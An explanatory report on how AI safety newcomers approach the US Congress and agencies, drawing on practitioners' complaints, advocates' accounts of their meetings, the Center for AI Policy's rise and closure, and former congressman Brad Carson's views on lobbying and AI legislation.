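# What AI Safety Newcomers Misjudge in Government, According to Policy Practitioners

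## The newcomers, the practitioners and the four claimed mistakes

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of the field concentrates on catastrophes, including existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The researchers, advocates and funders who put such risks first make up the safety community, and until about 2023 few of them had much to do with legislators. In spring 2023, a person who posts online as Orpheus was working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Orpheus asked people who worked on AI governance whether they had ever talked to a congressional staffer (an employee of a member of Congress or a congressional committee), and the vast majority had not. Orpheus then went to Washington and held about 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May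 and June. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Orpheus and hath on the web forum LessWrong, describes these events.

Others have followed, many of them with no earlier political experience. These newcomers now meet, work with and sometimes annoy practitioners, meaning the congressional staff, legislators, agency officials and lobbyists who know government from the inside. Practitioners keep making the same four complaints. They say newcomers underrate relationships and reputation, expect good arguments to persuade, overlook the interests of a legislator's constituents (the people who live in the district or state), and misread how bills and rules move through government. The complaints are plausible, but they are worth checking because people in any trade say roughly the same about recruits from outside it.

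### Routes into government

Fellowships are the most organised way in. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In a job advertisement from early 2026, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place another 35 that year, its largest cohort. It also runs a career accelerator that offers participants mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 each in career funding, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

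TechCongress, a general technology programme outside the safety community, does something similar on a smaller scale. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, including one who works on chip export controls for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The programme deliberately accepts people without government experience. *The Congressional innovation Fellowship*, also from TechCongress, tells applicants who have never worked in or with government that this is fine, because "We're not looking for that."

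Congressional offices take these people because they lack technical knowledge of their own. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer in *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that staffers come to him saying their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no further direction. His think tank runs a fellowship that instead teaches AI to people who already know Congress. Some critics object that technology fellowships too often have links to the industry. But congressional offices do want technical help, and any list of what newcomers get wrong should also mention that.

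Outside government, newcomers join think tanks, which develop policy ideas and brief officials on them, or advocacy groups, which press for particular measures. The two overlap a good deal. Not everyone who speaks for an advocacy group is a newcomer. Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's spokesman at a gathering of lawmakers described on Rep. Min's website, is a former Pentagon official.

Company policy teams are another, much richer employer. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, by Transformer's count from regulatory disclosures. These teams sometimes ask for what the safety community wants. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements. A safety researcher who joins such a team gains reach but works for a company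 with a commercial stake in the policies under debate. Finally, volunteers write to legislators or visit them.

### Offices, committees and agencies

Every member of Congress has a personal office. Orpheus ranks the policy staff in these offices by influence, from chief of staff down through legislative director, legislative assistant and legislative correspondent to interns and fellows. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025), which analysed 1,377 job advertisements from members' offices, is the best guide to their duties.

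The chief of staff is the member's most senior adviser and runs the office. The legislative director leads the policy team and briefs the member. A legislative assistant handles a portfolio of up to nine issues, drafts bills and amendments, and meets advocacy groups, often with two years or less of experience on Capitol Hill. A legislative correspondent, usually in an entry-level job, researches and drafts replies to constituents' mail. Orpheus mostly met assistants and correspondents, plus a few legislative directors. So when a newcomer thinks a meeting went well, it was generally with someone two or three ranks below the chief of staff.

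Titles don't fully show how much influence a staffer has, though. The Congressional Research Service found that people with similar titles can do different jobs, and someone told Orpheus that each office is its own start-up, which the member can run as he or she likes. An intern or fellow whom the member trusts on a subject can matter more than their rank suggests. This is part of the appeal of a fellowship, since a fellow ranks at the bottom but may know at least as much about a technical subject as anyone above them.

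Personal staff serve one member and deal with whatever comes up, while committee staff specialise in the committee's subjects, plan its hearings, find witnesses and draft legislation. The Senate has 24 committees, counting four that it shares with the House. Their policy staff generally answer either to the chair, who comes from the majority party, or to the ranking member, who leads the minority side. The Senate Employment Office lists three to five or more years of policy experience as preferred for a committee's professional policy staff, and eight to ten for the person who runs the staff.

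This matters because nearly every bill has to get through a committee, and the majority decides which bills get a vote. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the safety community, gives a rule of thumb in its guide *The US AI policy landscape* that committees matter more than personal offices, the majority more than the minority, and the Senate more than the House.

Agencies carry out what Congress and the president decide. They write detailed rules under existing laws, usually after inviting public comment, and also set technical standards, fund research and enforce the law. For instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced AI chips, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models. Most agency employees are civil servants, who stay when the presidency changes hands. The most senior officials are usually political appointees, who are picked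 by the president's team and tend to leave when the president does. A relationship with an appointee can therefore be very useful for two years and then stop being useful.

### What counts as lobbying

US law has two definitions of lobbying, and newcomers have to know both. One comes from tax law and applies to charities, the legal form of many research and advocacy groups. Under this definition, which the IRS applies, a charity lobbies when it contacts legislators or their staff, or urges the public to contact them, to propose, support or oppose legislation. Trying to influence the actions of executive agencies doesn't count, and neither does educational work. For example, a charity that explains to a staffer how a language model works is doing educational work, but it would be lobbying if it asked the staffer to support a bill.

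A charity may lobby, but by default lobbying must not be a substantial part of its activities. The IRS judges this case by case, considering volunteers' time as well as money. Most charities can instead choose a fixed spending limit, which the IRS sets out in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends, plus a percentage of further spending that falls in steps to 5%, up to a total of $1 million. A group that spends $2 million a year can spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying.

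The other definition governs public disclosure. According to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025), an organisation with its own lobbying staff must register only if an employee makes more than one lobbying contact and spends over 20% of their time on lobbying across three months, and the organisation spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Under this definition, contacts with executive officials about a rule or programme count, but testimony at hearings and formal comments on proposed rules do not. Volunteers are excluded because the law defines lobbyists as people who are paid, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. An advocate who asks a Commerce Department official for a tighter export rule is thus making a lobbying contact for disclosure purposes but is not lobbying for tax purposes.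 Disclosure records therefore miss a good part of what newcomers do, particularly in small groups.

### The Overton window

Both newcomers and practitioners talk constantly about the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without seeming extreme. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, which complains that people often misuse the term. In the original version, the edges of the window depend mainly on what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election", according to a definition quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*.

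The safety community tends to use "Overton window" more loosely. Orpheus left Washington thinking the window "extremely wide" because staffers who might have laughed at talk of extinction were curious about it. That is weak evidence by the original definition, since a staffer can be interested in a proposal that the member could never vote for. Fortune (2026) drew a similar conclusion in September, when it called the window "more open than ever" after Jacob Coxon's post about AI catastrophe passed 100 million views within days. A comparable post by Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Attention has plainly grown, but whether the window has moved depends on whether legislators think their voters will reward or punish them over the issue, which view counts don't measure.

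### Four claims that could be false

The practitioners' complaints are easy to agree with but harder to test. Most bills fail regardless of who backs them, so a newcomer's failure does not by itself show that the newcomer made a mistake. Testing each complaint requires comparing newcomers with experienced people.

Practitioners claim that relationships and reputation affect what government does more than newcomers think, and that newcomers lose influence as a result. This claim would gain support if the same request did better when it came from someone the office already trusted, or if a proposal failed because of who was promoting it. It would lose support if strangers regularly got meetings and then got their text into law. Newcomers may also no longer hold the belief that practitioners attribute to them. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* tells readers that relationship-building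 matters as much as expertise, that merit isn't the only driver of success, and that 20 or 30 informal coffee chats are not unusual for someone breaking into a new part of Washington. Newcomers who have read this know the advice, though they may not act on it.

The claim about argument is that newcomers expect a sound case to change what officials do, and that it seldom does. It would be supported by legislators who accepted that a risk was serious and then did nothing, or by trials in which a briefing did not change positions. It would be weakened if legislators changed position after a briefing while their political incentives stayed the same. That condition is hard to meet for AI because the technology, the news and public opinion have all been changing since 2023, so a legislator who changes position after a meeting might have done so anyway.

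Practitioners also complain that newcomers lose support by talking about humanity when they should be talking about the legislator's district. Whether this is right depends largely on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. 80,000 Hours cites a poll in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The poll shows which side is popular, but not whether anyone will vote on the issue. The claim would be more plausible if legislators act when local concern about AI rises, or if candidates win and lose over it. It would be less plausible if many legislators take up catastrophic risk with no visible interest from constituents and nothing to gain at the polls.

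The claim about procedure is the easiest of the four to check because Congress and the agencies publish much of what they do. Practitioners say newcomers misread how proposals become law, for example by putting their effort into a stand-alone bill when most measures pass as part of a larger bill that Congress cannot easily drop. Newcomers' proposals that went to the wrong committee, or arrived after the bill's text was final, would support the claim. The claim would be wrong, or at least the mistake would make no practical difference, if newcomers got provisions enacted about as often as established groups with similar resources and ambitions.

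### The evidence and its weak points

Eight kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and each has a characteristic weakness.

- Self-report, in which people describe the results of their own work, suffers from polite audiences: as Orpheus points out, staffers do not tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time.
- Practitioner testimony comes from people whose own standing rests on the skills they say newcomers lack.
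- In a press investigation, reporters choose the cases that make a story, and their sources may have scores to settle.
- With campaign counts, the organisation decides what to count and rarely knows what would have happened without it.
- The legislative record shows what passed and when, but seldom why.
- A case history deals with one outcome that had many causes, so almost any lesson can fit it.
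- Surveys collect opinions on AI from people who may never think about the subject when they vote.
- Experiments are the best guide to cause and effect, but they mostly concern other issues and small outcomes, such as whether an office grants a meeting.

Another problem with practitioner testimony is that few sitting staffers or officials write under their own names, so part of what they think is available only second-hand, through former colleagues, lobbyists and the newcomers who met them. For example, Hammond, who tells the story of staffers with no instructions, works at a think tank, and the staffers are anonymous. One exception is Lars Schönander, who worked at the same think tank before taking a TechCongress fellowship and a place with the majority staff of the Senate Small Business Committee. In a signed remark in TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, Schönander recalls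 having "always felt strange" about giving Congress recommendations without knowing what making policy there was like. The admission is candid, though TechCongress picked it for a page that recruits applicants.

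## Advocates' own reports of their first meetings in Congress

Newcomers have described their early meetings in Congress far more openly than staffers have. Several wrote long posts on forums that the AI safety community reads, and admitted mistakes that a press release would leave out. But these are self-reports, and most of the writers wanted something from their readers, such as donations or a change of strategy, so the posts are more reliable about what surprised the writers than about what they achieved.

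### Fifty to seventy meetings in two months

Before the 2023 trip to Washington, Orpheus had little political experience beyond a student political magazine and a university politics institute. The trip grew out of a policy paper Orpheus was helping to write, which proposed licensing advanced AI systems in response to a request for public comments on AI accountability from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Orpheus wanted to know how officials would react. Before going, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most thought talking to staffers was important but confusing, several encouraged it, and one fairly prominent person told Orpheus not to go.

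Orpheus easily got meetings by sending a short mass email to staffers who handled technology. A surprising number replied, and they wanted someone to tell them what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. Orpheus doubted that emails on any other subject would have produced so many meetings, so the trip doesn't show that strangers can usually get meetings with staffers.

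Only about 10% of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Many other staffers seemed sincerely worried about extinction, but they were glad that somebody else was working on it and did not expect their member to take it up. By the end, Orpheus had found about four staffers who cared a lot about the risk and were well placed to move a bill forward, or roughly one for every 15 meetings. Orpheus thought that most of the trip's value probably came from finding those few people and starting to get to know them. The practitioners agree on this point.

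Staffers also kept asking for draft legislation, which Orpheus didn't have. A draft bill gives a busy person something to react to and shows that the visitor has decided what the law should do. The response to the agency was more than 20 pages long, while the staffers wanted something short that looked like a bill. Halfway through the meetings, Orpheus started bringing a one-page summary, and later wished for business cards too.

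In a later review of the dialogue, Orpheus revised some of this advice. Telling officials that AI matters for national security had become less useful because most of them now accepted it. Orpheus instead recommended explaining specific dangers, especially misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend), and bringing draft text or a memo with a specific request for a specific agency. Orpheus also advised advocates, particularly those from foreign organisations, to argue from the US interests that officials are there to protect rather than appeal to "humanity". This extends the practitioners' complaint about constituents to the country as a whole, and Orpheus seems to have reached it through experience.

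Orpheus did not come to share all of the practitioners' views. Orpheus thought the people already working on AI policy in Washington were too protective of their territory and too quick to discourage newcomers from saying what they really thought. Orpheus also thought they had less of a hidden plan than outsiders supposed: "I don't think anyone has the ball."

### The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

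The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to turn such meetings into a permanent lobbying operation. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, recalled in a May 2025 fundraising appeal that it began in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience. When CAIP announced itself in August 2023, it had already proposed legislation to license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware they run on and let a federal authority shut down development in an emergency. It told policymakers openly that it was motivated by extinction risk, and it hoped to get a meaningful law passed while interest was high. In a hiring post that autumn, the Center for AI Policy (2023) described its first director, Thomas Larsen, as a former technical AI safety researcher and Green-Lowe, then legislative director, as a lawyer and policy analyst.

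Most of the volunteers left soon after the first professional hires, in winter 2023. Larsen left the following spring, partly because political change had proved harder than Larsen expected, according to Green-Lowe. Green-Lowe took over and built a government relations team of three, crediting each with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. Experienced people therefore did much of the lobbying in CAIP's last year or so, and its record only partly reflects the work of newcomers.

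By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe says its staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter. The meetings averaged about 53 a quarter over 23 months, so unless the pace rose sharply towards the end, this group was about 50 people in a Congress of 535 members. That is close to the tenth of offices that Orpheus found seriously interested.

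The number of meetings is weak evidence that offices welcome a group, since, as Green-Lowe concedes, even unwelcome groups can get one or two with a junior staffer. Continued work with an office is better evidence. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, for instance to strengthen a safety office's powers. Several others invited it to suggest additions to the annual defence policy bill and to government funding bills, which politeness did not require, and CAIP sent 15 proposals. However, Green-Lowe will not name the three offices because doing so would breach Washington norms, so outsiders cannot check what the edits changed.

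None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blames the 2023–24 Congress, which passed very little legislation. That is a fair defence, but it also means we can't tell from the outcome whether CAIP's methods worked. Nobody tracked, for comparison, similar offices that CAIP didn't visit or a more experienced lobby that asked for the same things.

Green-Lowe's account is more convincing on what went wrong. Staffers often asked what another interest group thought of CAIP's proposals, and which part of the public CAIP represented. CAIP lost credibility when it had nobody assigned to find out or to organise supporters. It later recruited student groups, and in February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks. Talk of banning or pausing research on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) produced "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while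 talk of mandatory safety audits got CAIP invited back. In April 2025 it rewrote its model bill to rely more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy, hoping to attract Republicans.

The Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a smaller bill, would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. A terrorist might order such DNA to make a weapon that an AI system had helped to design. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the bill. Green-Lowe found this astonishing, since many people in the safety community worry about this danger and endorsing a bill takes almost no effort.

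In 2024, several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, but in 2025 eight funders and donors turned it down. In its May appeal, CAIP reported about $150,000 in reserves and costs of $133,000 a month. It ran out of money and closed later that year.

### Quality times power

The appeal was the first of seven essays that Green-Lowe collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance*. Green-Lowe's central claim is that the value of the community's policy work is roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so better ideas achieve almost nothing if that power is near zero. Green-Lowe argues that good technical ideas spread by themselves because engineers want them, but policy ideas compete with hundreds of other causes for the same staffers' time and face opponents who stand to lose money.

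Winning the argument is therefore only a first step. Politicians have limited time and goodwill, so most want to back bills that can pass. They look for signs of a winning coalition, such as public support, sympathetic donors, or a committee chair who favours the bill. Green-Lowe thinks effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, ought to recognise this reasoning, because a legislator helps nobody by spending a year on a bill that cannot pass.

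That description fits badly with CAIP's own choice of bill. Green-Lowe said that binding rules of any kind on US developers were at the edge of what Congress would discuss. CAIP said it was preparing for a later moment, perhaps after an AI disaster, when Congress would want a ready-made plan. In the meantime, it was asking legislators to support a bill that, by its own theory, most of them had good reason to avoid.

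Green-Lowe then used job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn to count 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Many classifications were snap judgements, and Green-Lowe kept the list semi-private. Some researchers also brief officials, but Green-Lowe calculates that if all the researchers spent a tenth of their time doing so, at half an advocate's effectiveness, the ratio would still be nearly three to one.

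Green-Lowe argues against the three-to-one ratio by comparing researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is well worth having alongside a thousand builders, but a crew of two that assigns one person to surveying will finish very few houses. Green-Lowe considers most governance papers even further from the building work because they comment on policies that nobody has drafted. Someone would have to write the bill and someone else would have to win support for it before the paper could matter.

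The formula doesn't determine the best ratio of researchers to advocates. Suppose quality (Q) grows with the number of researchers R as Rᵃ, and power (P) grows with the number of advocates A as Aᵇ. For a fixed total number of people, Q × P is highest when R/A = a/b. If the exponents are equal, an even split is best. The existing ratio would be right only if quality responded 3.6 times as strongly to extra staff as power does. That seems unlikely for a field with fewer than 60 advocates, but nobody has measured either exponent.

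The formula also leaves out harm. Powerful advocacy for a bad policy is worse than none, and a good policy can lose support because of who backs it. One commenter on the essays argued that this had already happened when safety advocates took their proposals to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them, and Republicans then opposed ideas they had been fairly neutral about. Green-Lowe replied that the opposition was weak and that the mistake was relying on an executive order, which cannot have co-sponsors from the other party. Even if that is correct, the advocates had access and used it badly, and adding more advocates would not obviously have helped.

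### One hour per proposal

Green-Lowe explains why good ideas go unread by estimating how long a staffer can spend on each one. A hard-working staffer works 3,000 hours a year across six policy areas, or 500 hours per area. If technology is one of those areas and covers 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours. If there are 25 live AI proposals, each gets one hour a year. Part of that hour goes to emails, news and instructions from the boss, so the useful time is closer to 20 or 30 minutes. A former colleague of Green-Lowe's later repeated the figure as the time a staffer has for AI as a whole, but the original assumptions give 25 hours for that.

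The numbers are invented for illustration, and the result moves a long way when they change.

| Assumptions | Hours a year | Policy areas | AI's share of its area | Live AI proposals | Time per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's original | 3,000 | 6 | 1/20 | 25 | 1 hour |
| Nine policy areas | 3,000 | 9 | 1/20 | 25 | 40 minutes |
| Nine areas and a normal working year | 2,000 | 9 | 1/20 | 25 | 27 minutes |
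| Only five proposals get a serious look | 3,000 | 6 | 1/20 | 5 | 5 hours |
| AI takes a quarter of the technology time | 3,000 | 6 | 1/4 | 25 | 5 hours |
| Both of the last two changes | 3,000 | 6 | 1/4 | 5 | 25 hours |
| A fellow who works only on AI | 2,000 | 1 | all | 25 | 80 hours |

The Congressional Research Service found that legislative assistants cover up to nine areas, so the second and third rows are realistic for a busy personal office. Changing the length of the working year or the number of areas makes little difference. The assumption that staffers divide their time evenly matters more, and it is almost certainly wrong. A staffer whose member has decided to lead on AI may work on one bill for several days, while most offices won't work on it at all.

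The estimate is therefore a good reason to keep materials short, but a poor guide to which offices an advocate should visit. If attention is as uneven as Orpheus found, it makes more sense to look for the few offices that could give a proposal 25 hours, or for a fellow who could give it 80, than to plan short visits to every office based on an average of one hour. CAIP, with two lobbyists for the whole of Congress, seems to have ended up taking something like the first approach.

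### Missing facts and missing incentives

Green-Lowe was shocked by how many offices lacked basic facts. In December 2024, at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025, a member of Congress did not know that people can't simply look inside a large language model to see how it reaches its answers. In April 2025, the director of a member's district office asked for an explanation of what a data centre is.

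More recent testimony is similar. In mid-2026 the head of a French think tank, who had spent two years briefing European and international officials, wrote that the typical meeting with a senior policymaker still started below the most basic level of awareness. Congress was somewhat further along. By the writer's count, about 40 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three had reached the highest level of commitment on the writer's scale. The writer concluded that a lack of political will, rather than of research, was now holding back AI policy, and that advocates should keep seeking meetings.

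The essay reported that fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned existential risk, but a reader who had an AI model go through the submissions found that 7% raised loss of control or similar concerns, often in other words. The writer added the correction but maintained that fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned extinction. A writer who believes that nobody is discussing a danger may well search too narrowly for such discussion.

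In a post for people considering AI policy careers, a college student who had spoken to congressional staff defended the practitioners' claim that argument does little. The student had once believed that an hour with a state senator would be enough to convey the importance of existential risk, but had since concluded that legislators hear so many urgent claims that they judge them mainly by who is making them. According to the student, legislators wait for people they trust to vouch for an issue, then check how their supporters and interest groups would react. The student calls a compelling argument "table stakes", the minimum needed to be considered. But the student's main example, the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws, partly suggests that giving officials facts they lack can help. A rapid legal analysis seems to have helped change a senator's position.

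The two views conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different steps. A staffer who doesn't know that whistleblower laws leave out AI developers cannot propose a fix, but a single sentence can tell them. Orpheus, however, met many staffers who understood the danger, believed in it and still planned to do nothing. They lacked a reason for their own office to act. Explanation probably matters most when an office has no position and the request is small, and least when a company or party leader already objects.

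The French writer accepts much of this, expecting a single half-hour meeting to change almost nothing and recommending that several independent people repeat the message. A professional policy advocate who had come from corporate lobbying was more doubtful. Replying to the essay, the advocate described US policymakers as maximising votes and money, and thought their beliefs would be very hard to change if neither donors nor the public supported the request. The advocate's corporate employers had spent heavily on finding out which messages worked with which audiences, so the advocate also warned against cutting such research to pay for more meetings.

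None of these advocates could observe whether a conversation led to a decision, which matters most. Green-Lowe notes that Representative Tom Kean Jr., a candidate CAIP endorsed, later sent AI company chiefs a letter that echoed the wording of CAIP's questionnaire. This is the closest the accounts come to evidence of influence on a named legislator, but the similar wording could be a coincidence because the topic has a small vocabulary.

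### How funders and commenters answered

Funders mostly answered Green-Lowe in private, if at all. By his account, they said that other opportunities looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective route, or that third parties had advised against CAIP. At least one major donor said it estimated how much good a group's favoured laws would do if passed, then asked how close they came to passing. This formula, nearly the same as Q × P, led the donor to say no. Green-Lowe objected that CAIP's laws were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good. Such a formula can easily support either conclusion when the probability is small and the horizon is several years.

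Some commenters were willing to defer to the funders. One argued that when every major donor has declined to fund a well-known organisation, an outsider should suspect that the donors have a reason they won't publish, such as offended officials or a habit of crowding out better groups. Green-Lowe agreed that those would be good reasons but said that nobody had offered any. Another commenter, who worked in government relations and respected the CAIP team, suspected that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their donors had made high-profile donors nervous.

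Green-Lowe's former colleague gave a less flattering explanation after CAIP closed, saying that it had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and that its staff disagreed about direction, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. Asked in effect whether the work had made a difference, the colleague said "we don't really know". That admission probably deserves more weight than the meeting count, because the colleague had no more appeals to write and so had less reason to exaggerate CAIP's success. The colleague still thought that funders set too high a bar for advocacy, and guessed that it received about 2.5% of AI safety funding, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%.

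Green-Lowe's explanation was that the funders were mostly academics and too comfortable with research. The main target was Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving. A defender replied that Open Philanthropy talked constantly with people who had policy experience, and that such experience was a lot to ask of a core team of about ten. Green-Lowe countered that think-tank researchers are policy experts, but that this is different from having run a campaign or persuaded a particular politician to do a particular thing. Open Philanthropy did look for such people at some point. Its job advertisement *(Senior) Policy Advisor* sought one or two advisers from a range of political and professional backgrounds to build coalitions and direct money to AI policy work.

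The dispute has continued since CAIP closed. In the comments on a later post, *Stop donating to AI safety research*, one person pointed out that lobbying is opaque, so donors struggle to tell who is good at it. The commenter preferred ControlAI, which briefs legislators directly, because it writes a lot about its work. Judging groups by what they publish may be the only workable test for a donor with no contacts in Congress, but it puts groups at a disadvantage if their best work depends on keeping an office's confidence.

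## Testimony from former members, congressional staff and lobbyists

People who have worked inside Congress seldom write about what AI safety newcomers get wrong. They mention it in passing, in talks, interviews and slides about AI policy in general, so the record is patchy. They may be more honest in asides than in prepared complaints, but nobody has asked them all the same questions. Most of them now work for organisations that want something from Congress, and at least one takes money from the same donors as the newcomers.

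### Brad Carson's lessons from Congress

Brad Carson represented eastern Oklahoma in the House for two terms as a moderate Democrat, lost a Senate race in 2004 and later held senior posts at the Pentagon. While president of the University of Tulsa, he co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that presses for AI rules, and he left the university in 2025 to run ARI full time, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI*. ARI's senior vice president for government affairs, Satya Thallam, used to work on federal rulemaking for a Senate committee and the White House budget office, according to the House Administration Committee Democrats' *Short Biography* (2024).

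In Chuck Toddcast's *Interview Only w/Brad Carson* (2026), Carson said that Coefficient Giving is among ARI's biggest funders, and that ARI refuses corporate money but accepts gifts from employees of AI companies. He also runs a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and Anthropic contributes to it. Carson learned politics long before AI became a political issue, but he shares a funder with many newcomers and so has little reason to criticise them harshly in public.

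Carson told Roll Call that members are "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues" and can't be experts on all of them. They rely on their staff, whom he calls "a very important audience". In his view, staff often understand large language models well. As a former member, Carson could presumably ask to meet his old colleagues themselves. If he still puts effort into their staff, newcomers who only get to meet a legislative assistant probably aren't wasting their time.

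Carson is more pessimistic about argument, telling the podcast's host, Chuck Todd, that "good ideas don't just prevail because they're sound" and that even popular ones can lose. His example was the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024 but House leaders never brought to the floor before that Congress ended. He mistakenly said both chambers had passed it overwhelmingly, and said party leaders then stalled it under pressure from Meta. The bill's actual history arguably supports his point, since a handful of leaders stopped a bill that nearly the whole Senate supported. But he offered no evidence of the phone calls from Meta that he described, and House leaders publicly cited concerns about free speech instead.

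Carson says that many constituents worry about AI but that it's "not the top of mind for them in voting". He also describes a rebellion against data centres among religious, conservative Trump voters in Oklahoma. Data centres, unlike extinction, are a local issue, and Carson drew on this in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* (2025), a talk to technical researchers. He took a forecast that any AI researcher might cite, the industry's expected demand for power, and presented it from the neighbours' point of view. Few members of Congress can picture a gigawatt, so he converted the demand into about 75 reactors like the one at Three Mile Island. He also warned that it would be hard to get people to tolerate nuclear plants in their backyards for a technology that, by the companies' own account, is meant to take their jobs.

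In the same talk, Carson raised an objection that safety advocates don't often hear from allies. When he taught a course on terrorism, he asked students why terrorists nearly always choose guns and explosives over biological weapons. His answer was cost and difficulty. The September 11 attacks cost about $500,000, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with a billion dollars and well-trained scientists, killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway. He urged the audience to read the research on when violent groups use the capabilities they have. AI could change the answer by making such weapons easier to build, but an advocate who hasn't heard this objection will have trouble answering any staffer who has worked on counterterrorism.

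Carson also warns against passing laws too early. His March 2026 Senate testimony, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, is about Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. By his figure, only 7% of people had internet access when Congress passed it. Courts then had to apply its vague terms to products nobody had foreseen, and the companies became rich enough to defend the law. This advice is awkward for people whose case rests on acting before harm appears. To address this, Carson suggests letting the states experiment and starting with duties to test and report, which Congress could revise more easily than a grant of immunity.

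### Joining near-term harms to catastrophic risk

The safety community has often left near-term harms, such as biased algorithms or chatbots' effects on children, to other groups. Carson thinks these harms belong with catastrophic risk, and he has given two quite different reasons.

One is about democracy. In the 2025 talk, he said that people encounter recommendation algorithms 50 to 80 times a day, and that other systems already help decide who gets credit or which families the state investigates. He argued that these systems erode the shared facts and trust a democracy needs, and that a weakened democracy will be less able to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). He told Roll Call, "As the institutions become degraded, they'll be harder to use".

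That may be true, but Carson didn't try to measure any step of it. It is also slow, so a plan that begins by repairing public life is of little use to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. Todd told Carson that the country would not improve its democracy in time to get AI right.

The better reason is practical: a legislator who wants to help worried parents could have a reason to vote for requirements that also address catastrophic risks. In Coruzant's *Brad Carson Podcast Transcript*, Carson explains "reasonable guardrails" with examples that include child sexual abuse material, chatbots that coach children into self-harm, and AI help with biological and chemical weapons. One legal duty to test models for such dangers before release and report the results to the government could cover all of these. Carson expects voters' concern about jobs and children to push Congress to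 act eventually, so he wants the bill to include catastrophic risks when it does.

Congress could pass the popular restrictions on chatbots for minors and leave out weapons testing, and legislators who voted for the bill could still truthfully say they had acted on AI safety. To prevent this, the issues have to be joined in the bill itself, not only in speeches. The bill has to put both dangers under one testing requirement, so that removing one would mean rewriting the section.

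### Easy access, cheap agreement

*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay posted on LessWrong in early 2025 by a writer called JohnofCharleston, describes how Washington's policymakers think and explains how a newcomer can lose standing without noticing. JohnofCharleston gives no job or employer, citing only dozens of conversations about the Washington policy community over the previous year or so. The essay is therefore weaker testimony than Carson's, and its model has to be judged on its reasoning.

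JohnofCharleston says that anyone can schedule a meeting with congressional staff without deep credentials, that members are not much harder to reach, and that agencies are somewhat harder but openly ask for public comments. The meetings often go well, and many policymakers agree in principle, but then nothing happens.

JohnofCharleston says that proposals stall because the US government has many points at which someone can block a change, so a new policy needs a lot of people to move at once, and each of them has other work. Newcomers tend to conclude instead that they met the wrong people, got the wrong kind of yes, or have hidden lobbyists working against them, and he rejects all three explanations. A crisis solves the coordination problem because everyone turns to the same subject in the same week. Policymakers see little point in pushing before a crisis, and when one comes they will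 use whatever proposals are at hand. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, before any investigation had finished, and a huge bank rescue about three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

Newcomers lose credibility when they ask too soon for help with a policy far outside the Overton window, according to JohnofCharleston. Voicing strange opinions is harmless, since almost any policymaker will happily share "a heresy or two" with a stranger. But working on such a policy is slow, tedious and almost never succeeds, so asking for help with it suggests that the visitor either doesn't know how big changes happen or doesn't realise how radical the proposal is. The policymaker judges the visitor "not serious" and stays friendly, but stops listening to further suggestions.

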